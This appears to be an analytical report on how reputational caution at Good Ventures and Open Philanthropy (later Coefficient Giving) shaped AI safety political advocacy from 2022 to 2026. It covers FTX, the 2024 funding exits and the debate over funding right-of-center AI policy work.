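# How reputational caution among AI safety funders affected political advocacy, 2022 to 2026

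## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and why ties to effective altruism became a cost

AI safety advocacy is the work of persuading lawmakers, officials and voters to guard against the worst outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Advocates in the United States draft bills, brief congressional staff, commission polls and, lately, spend money on elections. They depend on donations, which for most of the past decade came from a small circle of people who shared ideas and often friends. After 2022, membership of that circle began to look like a liability. Some people in the field have since argued that donors became too cautious about whom they funded, and that conservatives stopped listening to advocates as a result.

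### Two overlapping communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and effort. It took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge a share of their income to charity, and partly in the United States, where the charity evaluator GiveWell ranked aid programs by the evidence for them. Its early causes were malaria, extreme poverty and factory farming. Some members reasoned that preventing a catastrophe that could end humanity would do more good than almost anything else, because so many future lives depend on humanity's survival, and AI became their top priority.

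The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, discuss how to reason and decide well. Yudkowsky had argued for years that a machine much smarter than people would probably destroy humanity, so members took AI risk seriously long before universities or governments did. Many people belong to both the rationality and effective altruism communities, and outsiders seldom tell the two apart.

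### How a grant travels

The largest donor to the field is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. The foundation has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy, which the couple built with GiveWell, to find and vet grants. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

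Open Philanthropy said it had no standard grant application. An investigator on its staff usually began with an hour-long phone call with a group, then typically spent one to three months working out activities, budget and likely problems. If the case looked strong, the investigator wrote it up for senior staff, who gave or refused "conditional approval", often within two weeks. Open Philanthropy then sent a formal recommendation to whoever held the money, for example Good Ventures, which ran its own legal checks and made the final decision. Grants that involved lobbying could take months at that stage. For AI governance, Open Philanthropy also opened a public call in 2024, which started with a short form.

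On paper, the donor makes the final decision. But donors funded over 99.5% of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, and most of the rest fell through because the grantee asked to cancel. That count comes from a page with payment data for 2023, so it mostly describes the years before Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024. Still, it suggests that any reluctance from a donor takes effect earlier, when an investigator wonders whether a call is worth making or senior staff consider what the donor will accept. A refusal at that stage leaves no entry in any list of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member of the board that governs the company where its grantmakers work, so staff had good opportunities to learn what the donors thought.

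Some screening for reputation is ordinary practice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, program officers could award up to a tenth of their grants without convincing senior staff, subject to "basic checks" for risks to the organization itself. The communications team's jobs also include "advising grantmakers on the risks of potential grants." Any large foundation might write the same, and neither passage is evidence that such advice ever stopped a grant.

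Open Philanthropy also refers grants to donors other than Good Ventures. These donors may accept or decline the referrals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance mentioned more than 20 other philanthropists who wanted to hear about such grants, but added in a footnote that, taken together, they did not act on most of the recommendations they received. A referral was therefore much less likely to be funded than a recommendation to Good Ventures. Referred grants were also harder to trace. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said that other donors provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed that year, and that its public grants database generally left their grants out. In November 2025, its new website replaced the database with a selection of featured grants for each program.

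### How large the funders are

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that philanthropic funding for AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. By 2024, Open Philanthropy guessed that the total was under $200 million a year, and compared that with roughly $10 billion for climate work in 2022.

Each funder counts its grants differently, so the figures below are only loosely comparable. The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and covers only technical research, because the letter gives no total for policy work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its totals cover all its causes and come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). A forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025),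 sorts the 89 groups in the 2025 round and assigns 86% of the money to AI. The figures for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, come from footnotes to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many numbers in the bulletin are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice.

| Funder | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
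|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and others through Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety only) | $46M (2024) | $157M | – | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | under half the 2025 sum (2024) | over $60M | about $177M, January to June | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $21.3M (second half of 2023) | $34.9M | $20M–$40M expected | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
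| Macroscopic Ventures | – | – | $100M planned | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

The estimate of Longview's growth in 2026 is based on a running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the start of the year to $266 million in June. That is weak evidence for such a large change. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that also makes grants, is even harder to compare with other funders because it is unclear how much of its money reaches other advocacy groups in a typical year. Its wealth comes largely from a cryptocurrency gift that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021, worth several hundred million dollars on paper at the time.

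The field of funders was much narrower in 2022 to 2024 than the right-hand columns suggest. In 2024 Open Philanthropy thought that the other philanthropists it advised would probably give more than $50 million to AI risk together, with each giving "far less" than it did. These are only bounds, so they don't give an exact share for Good Ventures. But a policy group that Good Ventures would not fund had perhaps three or four other sources for a grant large enough to pay a staff. The later growth in outside money helped such groups less than the total suggests, at least up to late 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported then that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly to global health.

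### What each kind of money may do

US law sorts the recipients into several legal forms, and three of them matter for advocacy.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, it may not support or oppose any candidate for office. It may lobby, which means urging legislators to pass or reject a bill, only within limits. A charity that chooses the tax code's fixed formula can use a fifth of its first $500,000 in annual spending for lobbying and a shrinking share of spending beyond that, up to $1 million a year. The rules are stricter for private foundations, which pay a penalty tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying. But a foundation may give a charity general support, which the charity may then spend on lobbying within its own limit.

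A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit that may lobby without limit for its cause and may spend on elections as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it does not have to disclose their names publicly.

A super PAC may raise and spend any amount on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

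A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may give money to a super PAC, whose filings then name the nonprofit but might not name its donors. A charity may not do this, so a foundation cannot buy an advertisement against a senator, and a donor who wants one has to use money outside the foundation. In the 2026 elections, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors binding rules for AI developers, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the allied super PACs, whose federal filings list them by name (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*).

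Good Ventures' advisers have their own 501(c)(4), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and the 2024 call for AI governance proposals offered general support to 501(c)(4) groups as well as charities. So the law explains why foundation money stayed out of elections, but not a refusal to pay for lobbying or persuasion.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Until November 2022 the field had another very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had taken up effective altruism as a student and said he was making money to give it away. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and within months had committed more than $100 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and similar causes. When customers tried to withdraw their deposits that November, FTX did not have the money and filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned, many promised grants never arrived, and groups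 that had already received money had to consider that the bankruptcy estate might ask for it back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

Open Philanthropy, in its review of 2023, wrote that the collapse "left a sizable funding gap" in AI risk and pandemic prevention. It also reported that its own available assets had fallen by half from their peak, then recovered to about three quarters of it. A group that was short of funding in 2023 may have been so because less money was available, regardless of its reputation.

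The damage to the movement's name is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had been EA's most famous donor, and MacAskill had advised the Future Fund. Journalists asked whether a philosophy of maximizing good had excused the fraud. Bankman-Fried had also been among the biggest donors in the 2022 midterms, and his publicly recorded donations went mostly to Democrats, so in Washington the EA label now suggested partisan money as well as crime.

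On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in an arrangement that put Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board for several years. Much of the press described the dismissal as a coup by people afraid of AI. An outside law firm later concluded that worries about product safety had not prompted it, but when OpenAI published that finding in March 2024, the coup account was already widely accepted. By then, reporters and political opponents were tracing AI policy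 groups' funding back to Moskovitz.

### The claim, link by link

Reputational caution means declining or avoiding a grant because association with the grantee, or with the donor's circle, may do reputational harm. A donor may fear that a grantee will damage the donor's reputation, and the natural response is to stop funding the group. A donor may also fear that their own name will hurt the grantee, in which case it makes more sense to help quietly or find the group another funder. Critics often treat these two worries as one.

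The argument that caution cost advocates their audience needs five things to be true:

1. Funders feared the association. Their own statements bear on this, as does testimony from staff and grantees. Donors have reasons to word such statements kindly, and people who lost grants have reasons of their own.
2. The fear changed grants. The best evidence would be two groups of similar quality with different reputations, or a break in the pattern after FTX or after 2024. Grant records list payments and hardly ever refusals, so on this point a gap in them can mean several things.
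3. Other donors did not fill the gap. Total giving can rise while one kind of group goes short, so this needs budgets for particular groups. It matters most for right-of-center AI policy work, a phrase that can mean work by conservative groups or work aimed at conservative audiences.
4. Advocacy capacity fell. Capacity is the staff, money, relationships and credible messengers that let a group influence lawmakers. Layoffs and closures would show a fall. A group that was never founded leaves no trace.
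5. Reach fell with it. Reach is access to a constituency and a hearing from it, which is not the same as winning its votes. Meetings, bill sponsors and invitations to testify would bear on it, and so would surveys.

Even a clear loss of reach among conservatives would not confirm the earlier steps in this argument, because conservatives had other reasons to become less receptive to AI safety advocacy. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that policymakers had less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and that the lobby against regulation was better organized. He could not say how much of the opposition was inevitable.

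Besides reputational caution, lack of conviction and limited staff time might explain funders' grant decisions. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and that she "didn't fully feel the urgency" of AI safety as some colleagues did. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that applications to its AI governance call had overwhelmed its staff and that it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken forward.

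In that announcement, Open Philanthropy called many of the applications strong, which counts against the idea that there were too few good applicants. It did not say how many came from conservatives. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a later version of the call that closed in January 2026, added a sentence welcoming proposals "from across the political spectrum". Coefficient Giving may have added it in response to a shortage of such proposals, or to critics.

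Open Philanthropy also preferred to fund research. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes its early grants for field-building, scholarships, career advice and training for officials. The 2024 call covered subjects from technical governance to law and threat modeling, described mostly in terms of "developing and vetting" ideas, and generally favored researchers who worked with think tanks or academic labs. An organization with these preferences would pass over lobbying groups, whatever their politics.

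Open Philanthropy was also slow to fund technical safety research, where reputation can hardly have been the obstacle. Berger wrote that it had spent too little on this research in 2024, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants. The same problems could have limited its spending on advocacy.

The grant evidence can help distinguish these explanations because they predict different patterns. Overworked staff should turn away groups of every political leaning at similar rates, and a preference for research should exclude left-leaning campaigners as readily as conservative ones. Caution about association should lead to refusals concentrated among groups with particular reputations. The strongest evidence of that caution would be a group that Open Philanthropy's staff thought worth funding and recommended to other donors, but that Good Ventures did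 not fund.

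## What Good Ventures announced in 2024 and how it explained itself

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff had been recommending. Berger (2024) shared the announcement, with his own notes, in *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

In 2024, Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the affected grantees. It would not close any whole program and expected to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already funded, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. The main reason it gave was that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", because every new cause and sub-cause took up its leaders' time and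 energy. They wanted fewer strategies, ones on which they felt "more bought in". The announcement did not mention reputation. It said that the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that the foundation was very likely giving up significant opportunities, and that the decision was the foundation's own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

The percentages refer to Good Ventures' budget and don't measure the harm to grantees. A cut of that size could include most of the large-donor funding for a small field, such as wild animal welfare.

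Berger went further than the announcement in his notes, writing that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention, so its program staff would face more constraints on what they could fund. The higher bar probably matters more for political advocacy than the list of exits does, because it gave staff a reason to hesitate over unusual grants in any area, at the early stage when a refusal leaves no record.

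Berger had earlier told the forum that Tuna had become more interested in engaging with the work, and that some decisions his staff had recently made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

In June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, argued under the post that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of what they considered their most valuable grants. He called this a huge shift and offered to bet on what a survey of the staff would find. A reply that appears to be Berger's accepted "non-trivial" but called "huge" a judgment call. Moskovitz wrote that of course it was true for the moment, because the staff "have no one else to refer the grants to", though he thought some donors for these areas existed and Berger's team was already talking to them.

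### The areas that grantees named

Neither the foundation nor Berger listed the exits, although several commenters asked them to. Berger named only research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new focus area, but Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it. Most of what outsiders know about the other exits comes from people close to the affected groups. One commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing, but was unsure how far the exit from gene editing went. Another said some exits involved AI. Habryka said they also covered work connected with the rationality community, including his own organization.

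No official list appears to have followed. When Good Ventures reopened some areas in October 2025, Berger named digital minds, research on humanity's long-run future and right-of-center AI policy work in his note.

Moskovitz said in the thread that he would not go into specific decisions because people used additional information as "additional attack surface area". He later explained that he had meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about where he had drawn each line.

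### What Moskovitz wrote

Moskovitz answered critics at length under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account and the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, so attributing them requires other evidence. Two saved copies of his profile page show many of the comments under his name, including his remarks on political retribution, paying for platforms and San Francisco politics. Neither copy includes his comments about "pain potential" and "PR risk", but another commenter quoted the opening of the first and the end of the second as Moskovitz's, which confirms that he wrote them. A few others can be attributed by their content, since only one of the two donors could write there about "our grantees" and about not trusting Open Philanthropy's judgment enough.

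Dustin Moskovitz complained that people kept paraphrasing him and asked them to quote him instead. He wrote that the cuts fell "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential", and warned in the same sentence that talk of "reputational risks" narrowed the mind too much. In another comment he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as resources he considered more finite than money.

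He gave several examples of the pain he meant:

- **Political retribution.** Moskovitz wrote of "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he called a stressful side job in an election year. He has been a large donor to Democratic campaigns. He offered this as a cost he was willing to bear because he had conviction about the work, so it is not a reason for any particular cut. It explains why he had less patience left for other fights.
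- **Blame for what grantees do later.** San Franciscans reviled the couple, he said, for supporting Chesa Boudin, the progressive district attorney whom voters recalled in 2022. Moskovitz had not voted for him. The only connection was a 2019 grant to a group that supported Boudin in later years, and the grant was for unrelated work. A public statement setting this out "helped a little on the margin".
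- **Paying for people he despises.** He did not want to wake up to find someone he "personally" loathed on a platform and then learn that he had paid for it.
- **FTX.** Having a second large foundation in the field had not protected him from reputational risk, he wrote. To outsiders he was "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'", SBF being Bankman-Fried.

Moskovitz told the Boudin story in reply to a suggestion that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker and let it take the blame for odd grants. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would not accept the excuse. He concluded that the public would hold the couple responsible for every grant that resulted from their decisions. This concern applies more strongly to advocacy than to research, because an advocacy group takes public positions, changes them, and endorses people its donors may dislike.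 Moskovitz did not draw that inference in his comments, but a donor who had been through the Boudin episode would have reason to.

Moskovitz had a different kind of objection to the rationality community. Rationalists prize "decoupling", the habit of judging a claim separately from the other views of the person who makes it. He thought this had become "a kind of purity test" that welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held one view that was both contrarian and true. He said rationalists made room for such people even in spaces that belonged to others, and he cited a recent forum post as a stark example without naming it. One commenter guessed that he meant the writer Richard Hanania, who had appeared at Manifest, a forecasting conference. The commenter objected that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Habryka answered that declining to dismiss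 someone is different from inviting them in, and that the community was very selective about whom it respected.

### Reputation, limited attention or disagreement

Moskovitz later retracted the comment that critics cite as an admission, but he did not deny that reputation was a factor. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong views about things that would damage their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that would harm them further. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", and added that he thought the harm fell on "the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". He later attached a note withdrawing his agreement because readers had misunderstood it, explaining that he had read the words after "or" as covering more than reputation. Habryka then said that he had meant them broadly too, so the two agreed more than the quarrel suggests. Elsewhere in the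 thread, Moskovitz freely described reputational harm but denied that it was the whole explanation.

A wish for better press doesn't explain well which areas Good Ventures chose to leave. A commenter observed that nearly all the hostile coverage of effective altruism in the previous year had been about AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy, and that the areas Good Ventures was leaving had attracted very little. A donor who cared only about press coverage would have cut AI safety, which Good Ventures kept funding. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue and said he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

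Habryka thought the caution would backfire. In his view, the unusual projects had attracted other donors, such as Tallinn, Buterin and Jed McCaleb (another cryptocurrency founder), and a funder who gave in to reputational threats would invite more threats. Moskovitz found the claim about donors counterintuitive. He had watched the movement become less and less appealing to other funders and believed its spread into so many marginal causes was part of the reason. Neither offered evidence beyond his own impressions of wealthy people.

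Limited attention explains the freeze on new causes well, but the individual cuts less well. Another commenter made this point by asking why research on digital minds should take up more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety, a far larger program. Moskovitz replied that he spent some energy on almost every cause, and that the effort was harder where he lacked conviction. Work on insects cost little money, but "it keeps building", with more and more small areas like it. On this account, attention and conviction can't really be separated, since he could bear much more trouble over AI safety or chickens than over shrimp.

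For part of the animal work, the reason was simple disagreement. Moskovitz said he had thought for a long time about whether money for insects would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, and was not yet convinced. But he also wrote that he generally believed the areas were all valuable "in expectation anyway", meaning that he expected them to do good on average. He made a point of saying that he was not arguing against research on digital minds and hoped someone else would pay for it. His objection was tactical. He wrote that such research "primes the idea" that AI safety is about machines waking up, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. His fear that one funded project would make the field's main argument harder to believe is, of all his comments, the closest to the concerns of people who lobby on AI.

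The foundation's official account is hardest to reconcile with its treatment of the rationality community. Good Ventures had described the areas it was leaving as sub-causes, but Habryka said the policy looked to him like "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". Moskovitz resented what he took to be an accusation of lying, but he partly accepted the description. He said he had first tried to make narrower cuts, but his impressions when he made a grant did not predict which outcomes he would later dislike, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it instead. He concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He said he couldn't know every grantee or separate himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise". He no longer wanted to answer for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed to do good on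 balance.

This is reputational caution in the sense used here, and it depends on donors having limited attention. A donor without time to examine each group's own conduct judges groups partly by their associations, and so stops funding good groups along with bad ones.

Several people in the thread thought the word "reputation" missed something more personal. One suggested that Moskovitz felt responsible for the consequences of his gifts and wanted to do fewer things well. He replied that endorsement described some of it, but not everything. His essay *Works in Progress*, which he linked in the discussion, describes a similar ethic, in which calculating the greatest good gives direction and duties limit how he gets there. He obeys the law, for example, without working out each time whether breaking it would do more good. Giving anonymously could protect a donor from blame, but it would not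 relieve a feeling of responsibility. Moskovitz described both fear of blame and a feeling of responsibility, and it is hard to say which was stronger.

Moskovitz's enthusiasm for other funders is ambiguous evidence about what worried him. If the main worry had been the effective altruism label, moving a controversial project to a less cautious donor would have done little good, as one commenter pointed out, because the press would still have described it as an effective altruist project. Moskovitz replied that spreading risky projects across donors sometimes reduced some of the risks. He also said that sharing the load meant more people to make decisions and defend them, which sounds more like exhaustion than concern about reputation.

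A donor's account of his own motives is good evidence that he had a worry, especially when admitting it makes him look bad. Moskovitz was writing for readers who look down on bending to appearances, so he had strong reason to play that motive down. He still mentioned reputational harm several times, with examples, which makes the first step in the argument, that funders feared the association, fairly secure. But he also had a reason to soften his disagreements, since grantees were reading, and he speaks for only one of the two people who made the decision.

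Moskovitz's account is much weaker evidence for the second link, that fear changed particular grants. Even if the fear was real, a group might have lost its money because he doubted its work. He also would not hear about ideas that staff dropped because they expected him to dislike them, so he could not have seen every effect of his decision. In an exchange with Habryka about the people who work at Open Philanthropy, he accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, said he had not aimed for it, and promised to try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's impression, because he did not work in the office.

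### Changes that followed

Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy handed its funding of effective altruism student groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local groups and runs conferences. It also decided to stop paying stipends to undergraduates who organized groups part-time, though AI safety groups kept their money for expenses such as retreats and food. Open Philanthropy said that funding student groups took a lot of energy and that the Centre, which already mentored organizers, was better placed to do it. It said the change was linked to Good Ventures' June decision only indirectly, through general consolidation, and that Good Ventures was not leaving the area.

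Open Philanthropy openly cited appearances as one reason for its decision on stipends. It reasoned that student organizers already had to explain unconventional ideas, and that it would be better if they did not also have to defend being paid, which was rare in other student groups. The stipends came to roughly $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. Open Philanthropy called the choice difficult because the payments had value, and in January 2025 it clarified that graduate students could still receive them.

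Habryka objected that giving up a cost-effective program to look frugal wastes money and is at odds with the purpose of a club that teaches cost-effectiveness. Another commenter answered that Open Philanthropy was still applying the principle, because it counted the effect on newcomers as one of the program's downsides. That seems the better argument for a recruitment program, where the impression on newcomers is a large part of what the money buys. The episode is still only loose support for the claim about advocacy, because staff rather than donors made the decision, and they worried about how a payment would look to students rather than whose name was attached to it.

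On October 15, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. According to its *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had wrongly concluded from the focus on risk that Open Philanthropy opposed AI development or technological progress in general. It described itself as strongly pro-technology and cited its funding of scientific research and of "Abundance" policies, which aim to make it easier to build things such as housing and infrastructure. It also wanted room to fund work on the benefits of AI. Its two minor reasons were that it is better to say what one is for than what one is against, and that the new name was shorter.

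Open Philanthropy was open about renaming the program to manage its image, but its explanation was about seeming hostile to technology and did not mention effective altruism. Critics who call AI safety groups opponents of progress often mention their effective altruist donors too, so a new name could help with both associations. Open Philanthropy said that it was "not exiting any grantmaking areas", that it would evaluate grants as before, and that most of its money would still go to preventing catastrophes. The renaming is therefore not evidence that its grants changed.

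A month later the whole organization became Coefficient Giving. By then it was raising money from many donors, which is enough to explain the new name. The change also fits what Moskovitz had asked for in the June 2024 thread. He wanted a future Open Philanthropy "not synonymous" with Good Ventures, where he would be one important donor among several. His reasons then were partly reputational, since he was tired of being blamed even for things the organization did not do. He also wanted other people to have a say, and he offered to leave its board if that would help.

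## The dispute over right-of-center policy groups

Neither Good Ventures' June 2024 announcement nor Berger's notes on it mentioned conservatives. The claim that the foundation avoided them came from Habryka, in a LessWrong comment written during the 2024 presidential campaign. He wrote that, as far as he could piece together from things he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He thought this was because Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party and wanted no link with anything "right-coded", or associated with the right. Habryka expected the damage to go well beyond the refused grants. He predicted that policy groups that depended on Open Philanthropy's money would avoid conservatives for fear of losing all of it, and that AI policy would become a partisan issue.

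He opened the comment by warning that he was speculating about deliberate image management and was more likely than usual to be wrong about it, though he was "quite confident of the broad trends". Someone later reposted the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum without that warning.

Habryka narrowed his claim considerably when readers pressed him for detail. One of them raised the Horizon Fellowship, which places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices and receives Good Ventures money. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy funded openly bipartisan work and did not require its grantees to lean left. But he expected Horizon's funding to be in some danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly thanked the program, and he did not expect the same if the fellow were a Democrat. He also believed that many of Open Philanthropy's staff would love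 to fund more groups on the right.

When someone asked for examples, Habryka said he knew of no public ones and felt uncomfortable disclosing what he had heard privately about organizations. He pointed instead to Moskovitz's political donations, which he put at $24 million for Joe Biden in 2020. Those donations clearly show which party Moskovitz supports, but they are weak evidence about how he judges a grant to a think tank.

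Another commenter, who was less bothered by political caution than Habryka, agreed with him on this point and thought that many of the bipartisan projects Open Philanthropy funded were "quite left-coded". They suggested asking what share of a bipartisan group's staff is Republican, because an almost entirely Democratic staff may know few Republicans and have little interest in their ideas. They acknowledged that some such groups do the work well. An outsider could check the staff's partisan makeup, unlike Habryka's private reports.

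### What Muehlhauser confirmed

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024 that he kept encountering misconceptions about what his organization funded, and that most of the guesses he had seen about why it declined to fund something were wrong. He said almost all the policy work it funded in the United States was nonpartisan or bipartisan and engaged with policymakers in both parties. But he said most people in the field, regardless of who funded them, were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side, so he considered work that engages conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". His team regularly recommended right-of-center funding opportunities to several funders, he said.

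One reader asked whether it meant anything that this last sentence did not mention Good Ventures. The reader did not object to donors declining work that conflicts with their values, but argued that a donor so important to a field should be open about what it will not fund, so that others can adjust. Someone who cares about the neglected work might then take a well-paid job and donate to it, instead of starting a group that the main funder would turn away.

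Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but were "pretty far from" what Habryka had described. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, but no answer appears in the thread.

Habryka complained that most readers of the original post must have concluded that Good Ventures had no real objection to right-of-center grants. He had a point. Each sentence in the post may have been accurate, but Muehlhauser left out the information a conservative applicant most needed until a reader asked for it.

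Some of the disagreement arises because "right-of-center" work can mean either work aimed at conservatives or advocacy that is itself right of center. Muehlhauser said Good Ventures directly funded many groups that engage with Republicans, and he expected them to do more of this now that Republicans had won the White House and both houses of Congress. Good Ventures was reluctant to fund the second kind, which probably means work by conservative groups, though he never defined it.

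### Whether money or projects were scarce

Muehlhauser thought Good Ventures' reluctance should not change what people did. He wrote that his team had been looking for right-of-center policy projects for years, and that it was short of projects that looked likely to reduce catastrophic risk, not of funding. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, "maybe tens of millions". He couldn't promise to recommend any applicant, but he said his team had consistently been able to help such projects find money.

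Habryka did not believe this. He thought Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could do good work in the area, and that this resulted from earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two such projects that had found funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and thought that involvement had, on the whole, slightly hurt them. Muehlhauser guessed that in those cases his team had considered the project weak even after counting its politics in its favor. He asked Habryka to send promising people to the open call.

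If either account is right, Muehlhauser would have received few good conservative proposals. Muehlhauser's explanation is that few conservatives wanted to work on catastrophic AI risk, and that more money would not have quickly changed this. Habryka's is that such people existed but had no reason to approach a funder they thought was hostile, so the funder would not have found them through its own contacts. Muehlhauser's remark that the field's contacts lean left gives Habryka's account some support. It doesn't show that Good Ventures caused the lean, since a movement that grew up around Oxford and the Bay Area would probably have had few Republican contacts anyway.

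Habryka also doubted the standard Muehlhauser's team applied. Open Philanthropy has to stay on good terms with its main donor, and staff who repeatedly disagree with that donor are under pressure to stop. Habryka therefore expected Open Philanthropy to be worse at estimating the value of grants on which Good Ventures had strong views related to reputation. If he was right, a grantmaker could sincerely find that few conservative projects met the standard and still be mistaken. The best test would be for a funder with different contacts and no such donor to please to search for a year. If it also found only a handful of good projects, Muehlhauser's account would be much more credible.

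### Habryka's later version

Habryka made the case again in a podcast with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, published in April 2025. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), his main claim was that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

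This version is more precise than the 2024 one, and it fits better with the higher bar Berger had described for grants that might draw on the donors' attention. It also suggests how a reluctance about "some kinds" of advocacy could spread, since grantmakers who could not easily ask the donors which kinds they meant would avoid more of it than those who could.

The timing Habryka gave fits a change of management as well as a more anxious donor, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was stepping back from that role in the same period, and Berger has been chief executive since 2023. One reader of the 2024 comment thought Open Philanthropy should be expected to become an ordinary, risk-averse foundation once its most politically strategic leader had gone. A commenter under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, as posted on LessWrong,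 had read through about four years of Open Philanthropy's grants and thought that almost all those likely to help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. Habryka himself guessed that an Open Philanthropy still run by Karnofsky would probably be good for the world.

### October 2025 and after

On October 1, 2025, Berger wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures was open to considering "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". It would judge them case by case for now, and he hoped to set out clearer parameters later. He did not consider this a "huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and expected to find money for the best opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

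Berger's wording supports parts of both earlier accounts. If the range of acceptable right-of-center work was now wider, some of that work must have been acceptable before, contrary to the sweeping version of Habryka's claim. The restriction Muehlhauser had described must also have been real and lasted until then. The new terms were more cautious than those for digital minds, a subject Good Ventures had declined to fund in 2024 but on which Berger said, without qualification, that it was open to supporting work his staff recommended. Case-by-case review helps the staff, who can now bring a proposal to the donors, more than it helps the founder of a conservative group, who still can't tell in advance what the donors will accept.

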